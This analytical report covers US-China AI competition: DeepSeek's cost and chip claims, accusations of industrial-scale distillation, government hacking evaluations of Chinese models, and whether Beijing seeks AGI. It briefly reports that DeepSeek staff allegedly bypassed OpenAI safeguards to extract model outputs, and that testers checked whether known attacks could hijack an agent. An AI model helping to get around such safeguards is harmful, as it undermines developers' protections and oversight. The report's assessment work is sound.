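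Trump called the release a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard" by it, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He thought they were doing a "crappy job" of tracking Chinese progress and still had little access inside Chinese technology companies.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

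A fully open model comes with its code and training data as well as its weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). DeepSeek published its models' weights and a good deal about its methods, so outsiders could test the models, as CAISI later did. But outsiders could not see the training data, the company's full stock of chips or its total spending.

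They also could not see who was using the models. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, said in the same newspaper article that there was still "a huge gap in our understanding" of how much China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.

Part of what surprised people about DeepSeek was already public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before the market fell, included the $5.6 million figure. It also disclosed that DeepSeek had used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so a careful reader could have known before the new year that R1 was coming. Analysts didn't need better access inside Chinese companies to learn this, though such access might have revealed DeepSeek's chips and spending.

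### Checking the $5.6 million

Outsiders can check part of the cost figure with arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. About two of the six compute the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the model, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore about

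6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this main stage of training, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. The chip was Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 and is slower at very high-precision arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Its peak speed for training should therefore match the H100's, which is about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips achieved about 35% of that.

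This rate is ordinary, so the claim does not depend on extraordinary efficiency. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3 models in 2024. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chips' peak speed, and its chips achieved only about 17% of that higher peak.

An analyst who overlooked the mixture-of-experts design would have reached the opposite conclusion and accused DeepSeek of lying. Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have required each chip to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak, an impossible speed.

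The check is better at catching large lies than small ones. Even at full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek could not credibly have claimed fewer. If it had used twice the hours it reported, its chips would have run slowly, but still at a plausible speed. The calculation also relies on DeepSeek's reported token count, which nobody can verify from the weights.

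The dollar figure comes from multiplying all the reported chip-hours, including two short later stages, by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is plausible for one final training run, but it excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek itself wrote, earlier research and experiments. It also does not cover buying the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would cost about $61 million. The figure was for V3, although many people attributed it to R1.

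### How many chips?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, but it needed more chips for experiments and for serving users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek serving users with H800s, in groups of 32 that process prompts and groups of 144 that generate replies. DeepSeek's total number of chips cannot be estimated from the size of these groups. High-Flyer's engineers had also described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

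In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought he had confused the H100 with the whole family of chips it belongs to. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of that family, most of them weaker versions made for China, as well as the A100s. It put their spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The House Select Committee on China used SemiAnalysis's chip count in its April 2025 findings.

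| Who gave the figure | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | Its own account of one training run |
| High-Flyer | About 10,000 A100s | Its engineers' description of their cluster |
| Wang | About 50,000 H100s | No source given |
| SemiAnalysis | 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s | Its own estimate |
| House Select Committee on China | At least 60,000 in all | SemiAnalysis |

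The last two rows amount to one estimate, since the committee did not count anything itself.

PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reported the committee's finding that DeepSeek's model "appears to be" powered by restricted Nvidia chips. But Nvidia could legally sell most of the chips in the estimate to China before they were restricted: A100s until the autumn of 2022, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Only the 10,000 H100s, if they exist, would suggest smuggling.

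The committee cited Nvidia's large sales to Singapore as evidence of smuggling. Nvidia replied that the figures showed where customers were billed, and that the goods went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, but not to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that news reports linked to Nvidia chips and DeepSeek. The charges alone do not show that any chips reached DeepSeek.

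A stock of 60,000 chips would be consistent with the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3. Running all year, that many chips would provide about 526 million chip-hours, and V3's reported training would have used about half of one per cent of them. Commentators who treated the two figures as contradictory were comparing the cost of one training run with the equipment of a whole company.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

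Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3. American developers' terms of use forbid customers from copying a leading model this way.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used those models to grade and filter training data. It also said that R1's reasoning contained phrases typical of OpenAI's models. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully. The phrases are weak evidence, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on the web could learn the same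 phrases. OpenAI's account records would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot examine them, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens through proxy services and shared subscriptions, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

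Some of the details about DeepSeek cannot be right. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, after both models, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period given. DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the account. The agencies also list the skills they say DeepSeek copied, but they don't give the number of accounts or requests in that passage.

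They also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the effort that went into the campaigns is a poor measure of what they achieved. Team B similarly treated heavy Soviet spending on finding submarines as a sign that Moscow might have succeeded.

The amount of copied text is not enough to tell how much it helped. If DeepSeek took 10 billion tokens, they would make up less than 0.1% of V3's training text. But a little good data can matter a great deal in the last stage of training, when developers teach a model how to answer. That stage took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, the tokens would have cost $100,000, which would barely change the $5.6 million training cost. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to repeat research that American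 companies had already paid for.

In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but argued that they did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. If the three agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall well behind once American companies block it, whereas if Chan is right, their progress should slow only a little.

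China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

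The complaint about evidence has some force, at least for readers without access to secret material. The charge of double standards is weaker, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others distil it, while the Americans accuse Chinese companies of breaking terms of use and hiding their identities.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation, which they announced under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). American companies told the committees directly that they were using Chinese models. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved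 several Chinese models.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column on the report, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can also run them privately. The data could also overstate Chinese models' share, since it omits usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

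The committees' claims about copying have less public evidence behind them. They concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities taken from American models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite "federal investigations" and list the September advisory among their sources. They also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, which may contain better evidence. A reader who can't see the annex and counts the advisory and the House report as two confirmations is probably counting the same material twice, as readers did with Curveball's reports on Iraq.

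The committees also warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary security tests would miss. Uren called this part of the report "handwavy" and thought the warning applied to any AI system.

### Opposite lessons

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for exports of the H20, then said in July that it would grant them. That month it also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to assess regularly how fast they were adopting AI compared with rivals such as China. The order addressed concern about American use of AI more than Warner's complaint about tracking Chinese companies.

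By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to the copying of American models. In April the administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploited them, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). A House bill proposed sanctions on companies that did this, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation. The September advisory recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. A Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal systems, and the November report proposed extending the ban to other Chinese models and to sensitive uses in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge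 ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren preferred the report's proposal to build better American open-weight models, since companies chose the Chinese ones largely because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

Some officials found the copying reassuring. At a House hearing in April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte called DeepSeek's reported distillation a "silver lining" because it showed that China still relied on American innovation (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models. The November report treated the copying as a reason for alarm. Both views could be right, because a company that copies may never lead but may still sell a nearly equal model for much less.

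People also disagreed about export controls. Tim Fist of IFP argued in testimony to Congress that DeepSeek's rise was no reason to abandon them. DeepSeek used American chips, and its founder had said that his problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, summarised a report that instead stressed that Chinese developers were staying competitive despite the restrictions by spreading their models widely.

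V3 is a poor test of either view. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do after stricter controls cut off new supplies of that chip.

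## Government tests of released Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

Eight months after DeepSeek's R1 shook the markets, the US government's CAISI published results from its own tests of DeepSeek's models. The weights were public, so CAISI did not have to rely on the company's claims or on estimates of its chips. It later tested models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), including one model that it tested jointly with UK AISI in July 2026. The best American models did better overall in each case, but estimates of how far the Chinese models lagged ranged from two months to a year.

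### From DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to test leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. An American model of similar ability also cost 35% less to use.

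Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The gap with American models depended heavily on the subject. K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On a mathematics test with 58 problems, K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%, a difference of less than one problem.

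DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, had a similar profile. The table gives some of the results that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97% | 92% | 100% |
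| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 Pro scored close to Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and well below it on the next three. Its hacking figure is partly an estimate, because CAISI tested it on only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

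### Turning scores into months

The same statistical model produced the overall scores. A simple average of percentages would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others. CAISI instead borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

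p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. In general, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, then scales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

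GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is therefore

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

CAISI has also described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which gives about 14, a difference due only to rounding.

A twelvefold difference in odds can look large or small depending on the task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99.6% of the time, so the two look nearly equal on easy tests. This is one reason to be wary of gaps given in percentages. For example, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

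CAISI converts a score into a lag by looking for an earlier American model of about the same ability. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models over time, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points, which is about half a month at that rate. The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, a threefold difference in odds. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, while DeepSeek has put its own lag at three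 to six months.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The news outlet Axios said that China had erased America's lead, and shares in several American technology companies fell. The AI blogger thezvi complained in *On Kimi K3* that Axios had relied on a single ranking, from the website Arena. Government testers published their results a week after the release.

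UK AISI and CAISI tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability, and only with a small set of benchmarks, because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model before it published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target.

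The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages in the table.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Leading American models |
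|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 did not gain full control in any of its 41 tries, but it might still be able to. A model with a 5% chance on each flaw would fail at all 41 about one time in eight (0.95 to the power of 41). K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms and a way through that was put there deliberately.

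The American average of 76.2% needs some care because, as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) pointed out, the testers did not name the models behind it. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had given ExploitBench scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public. The unnamed group must therefore have included a stronger model, or the testers ran the benchmark differently. K3's score was much closer to GPT-5.5's than to that group's average. GPT-5.5 was about three months old and still ahead, so K3 probably lagged by more than three months on this benchmark.

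The testers also switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but a criminal who rents an American model has to get past those filters. K3 attempted everything the testers asked, so it could be more useful to an attacker than a filtered American model, despite its lower score. The filters may also help explain why K3 is weak at hacking, since a company that distilled Claude would have received few answers about it.

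### Estimates of the lag and the interests behind them

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on one lacks hacking skill or planning ability.

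AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Once an American model has a dangerous skill, defenders have a few months before anyone can download a model with the same skill and no safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic defences.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months as Washington tightened controls on rented chips and American companies blocked distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the gap at three to twelve months, according to the Chinese translation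 in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | Lag | Models compared | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, as read by CAISI | About 2 months | V4 Pro | DeepSeek sells the model |
| CAISI, May | About 8 months | V4 Pro | Its department promotes American AI |
| CAISI, July | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 | The same |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | An American ally that wants companies to improve their defences |
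| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 | Sells no models, but OpenAI funded one of its benchmarks |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months | Open-weight models | Promotes open-source software |
| thezvi | At least 4, probably 6 months | Kimi K3 | Opposes selling China more chips |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | 3–12 months | Chinese models in general | Wants more government action on Chinese AI |

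These interests favour different estimates of the lag. A Commerce Department that wants customers to buy American has reason to prefer a long lag, while an official who wants money for cyber defence has reason to prefer a short one. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and a small or shrinking lead strengthens the case for the chip controls that Anthropic supports. But a large lead is good advertising for its models. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, stressed AISI's finding that the gap had shrunk in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*.

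Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates were made on different dates. If lag means the age of the American model that matches China's best, it grows by a month for every month without a better Chinese release. V4 Pro's eight-month lag in April would have grown to nearly ten months by mid-June, when the release of GLM-5.2 reduced it. Rankings also change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one public index in July and ninth by mid-September.

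In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner in an investigation of Chinese models went further, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their main evidence was a September report by an unnamed American developer, a competitor of Z.ai, that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But that is still a lag of about five months, which is within AISI's range. The committees were more persuasive about the danger of those months, because the models of April 2026 had brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

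The committees added that NIST had identified Z.ai's model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. By then NIST had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre's page on the NIST website still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its news.

### Objections to the tests

Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, which contribute much of the measured gap. CAISI keeps them private because questions and answers from public tests end up on the web, and AI companies train on web text. Such training may have raised V4 Pro's score on the public software benchmark, where it was 5 points behind Opus 4.6. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, the private one. But PortBench is also a different kind of task, and V4 Pro may be worse at it.

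CAISI took some precautions to test the Chinese models fairly. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. But it ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and reached the American ones through commercial services, so the private questions passed through systems run by American companies. A Chinese developer could reasonably question whether CAISI can be sure that nobody trained on them, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

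A tester can also influence the result by choosing the benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its set for V4 Pro in advance, which prevents it from dropping tests after seeing the results, but the set could still favour one side. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and V4 Pro did badly on the only test in one of them, abstract reasoning. In July, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it left that field out and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. This made GLM-5.2 seem four months of American progress ahead of V4 Pro, but some of the apparent gain probably came from the change of tests. The two Chinese models had scored within about three points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking.

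A private test can also favour Chinese models. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security built simulated web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five American models did better than GLM-5.3. Each simulation had 14 flaws, so the two Chinese models differed by about one flaw per simulation. The company did not test any Anthropic models, and it ran the models inside its own attack software. The test measured how well models find flaws, while ExploitBench measures whether they can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

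A single ability score can hide such differences. Under CAISI's formula, a model with a lower score should do worse on every task, yet V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test. NIST has itself warned that common methods of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions and mismeasure uncertainty. The warning applies to the eight-month figure because its margin of error covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tests.

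The hardest objection for CAISI to answer is that it belongs to a competing government. When it published its first test, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The renamed centre is hardly neutral, because its duties include testing adversaries' systems and working with NIST to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

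But CAISI has also published results that Lutnick would not have wanted. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 while it carried out tasks for a user. UK AISI provides a partial check on CAISI's work, because it used different hacking tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The two institutes are partners and their governments are allies, so their similar results would not persuade Beijing. Chinese researchers could do more to settle the matter by downloading the same weights and running the public tests themselves.

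AISI also admits to a bias in the other direction. It did not tune the open-weight models for their best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. An attacker who spends months adapting a downloaded model may get more from it than the testers did.

### Models that stay inside the company

A test of a released model gives only a lower bound on what its developer has. If V4 Pro matches GPT-5, DeepSeek can build a model at least that good. DeepSeek may have a better model that it has not released, and no test of V4 Pro can show how much better that model is. American companies hold models back too, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the measured one.

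Business incentives suggest that the best Chinese companies are not holding much back. thezvi argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, which made it look closer to the frontier in January 2025 than it was. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong, which gives it good reason to show its best work. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so its release gave no sign of a sudden advance. The argument from incentives is weaker for a model that an army or security service builds for itself, because the builder has no customers to impress.

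The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the measured lag would grow even if Chinese developers were no less capable. Release delays are also ambiguous, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company lacks chips or is hiding a model. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

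Analysts can still learn something about hidden models from released ones. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese company has a model equal to the American frontier. They think the chance that the company would release only a model eight months behind is 40% if it has a frontier model and 90% if it doesn't. When the company releases only the weaker model, their estimate of the probability that it is hiding a better one should fall to about 5% (0.04 divided by 0.85). But if they assume that a company with a secret model would always release a weaker one to mislead them, the probability rises slightly, to 11% (0.1 divided by 0.91). The Air Force reasoned this way about the missing Soviet missile sites.

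Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the fear that China has a hidden advantage has persisted through a year of tests that consistently put China behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes visiting Washington and asking people who wanted a larger American lead how large it would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer.

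## Whether China is racing to build general AI

Tests of released models show roughly what Chinese developers can build, but not what Chinese leaders want AI for. Many American officials and executives think Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In the most alarming version of this view, Beijing wants such a system to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other country could resist China.

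In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The security company Recorded Future wrote in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that people in both countries "almost certainly" see leadership in that race as critical to national security. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), described the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and said the Party was already building its army for an AI-enabled battlefield.

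China has said openly since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its leaders could want that without wanting AGI, and they could want AGI without planning to dominate anyone with it. Recorded Future based its report on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and chips, which are better evidence of what China can do than of what its leaders intend.

### Speeches and state plans

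RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that officials in Beijing talk about AI mainly as a tool for the economy and industry, while people in Washington sometimes talk of a race to AGI. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries by 2030. Its "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

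Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He describes several separate contests in this testimony and in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies are trying to get more out of scarce chips, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely. They also want as many people as possible to use their models, which is one reason they give them away. And they are putting AI into cars, drones and robots, where China has a manufacturing advantage. Unitree, for example, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

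Translation adds to the confusion. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission now distinguishes the Chinese term from the Western one, saying the Chinese term refers to systems with broad abilities that are meant to serve goals such as manufacturing productivity rather than to rival the human mind. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore infer a race that the Chinese author did not intend. But because the phrase is ambiguous, it doesn't rule out an interest in AGI.

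Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest with the United States. *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS (Remler, 2026), quotes Xi Jinping calling technology "the main arena of international competition". According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI in September as the main battleground of the rivalry. Chen's position gives him reason to stress rivalry, and neither man said that AGI was the goal.

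In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development. It is good evidence that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, but that could be because they want it or because they fear it.

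Public plans are instructions to local officials and companies, so they are a good guide to what most of the Chinese state will work on, but a poor guide to anything the leadership wants to keep secret. Foreign readers also tend to treat a plan's targets as results, which Qian lists among the main reasons Americans overestimate China's position.

### Money and chips

China's spending does not look like a crash programme for AGI. RAND describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing power, and many local laboratories and pilot zones. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's annual average.

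But low spending can result from a lack of means as well as a lack of interest. Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals and cannot freely buy the best chips. Chan himself says they focus on efficiency partly because of these limits. If export controls stop a country from racing, its budget may look much like that of a country that never wanted to race.

Chan sees something like a Manhattan Project only in chips. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Beijing evidently can run a national crash programme, and chose to do so for chips. Supporters of the race theory can reply that China needs the chips before it can build AGI.

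How Beijing distributes the chips it has is more informative. RAND calls the allocation inefficient and wasteful, with government support spread across many companies and regions. Beijing has also steered Chinese companies away from Nvidia's H200, even after Washington approved some sales. President Trump said this was because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. That choice leaves Chinese companies with less computing power. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

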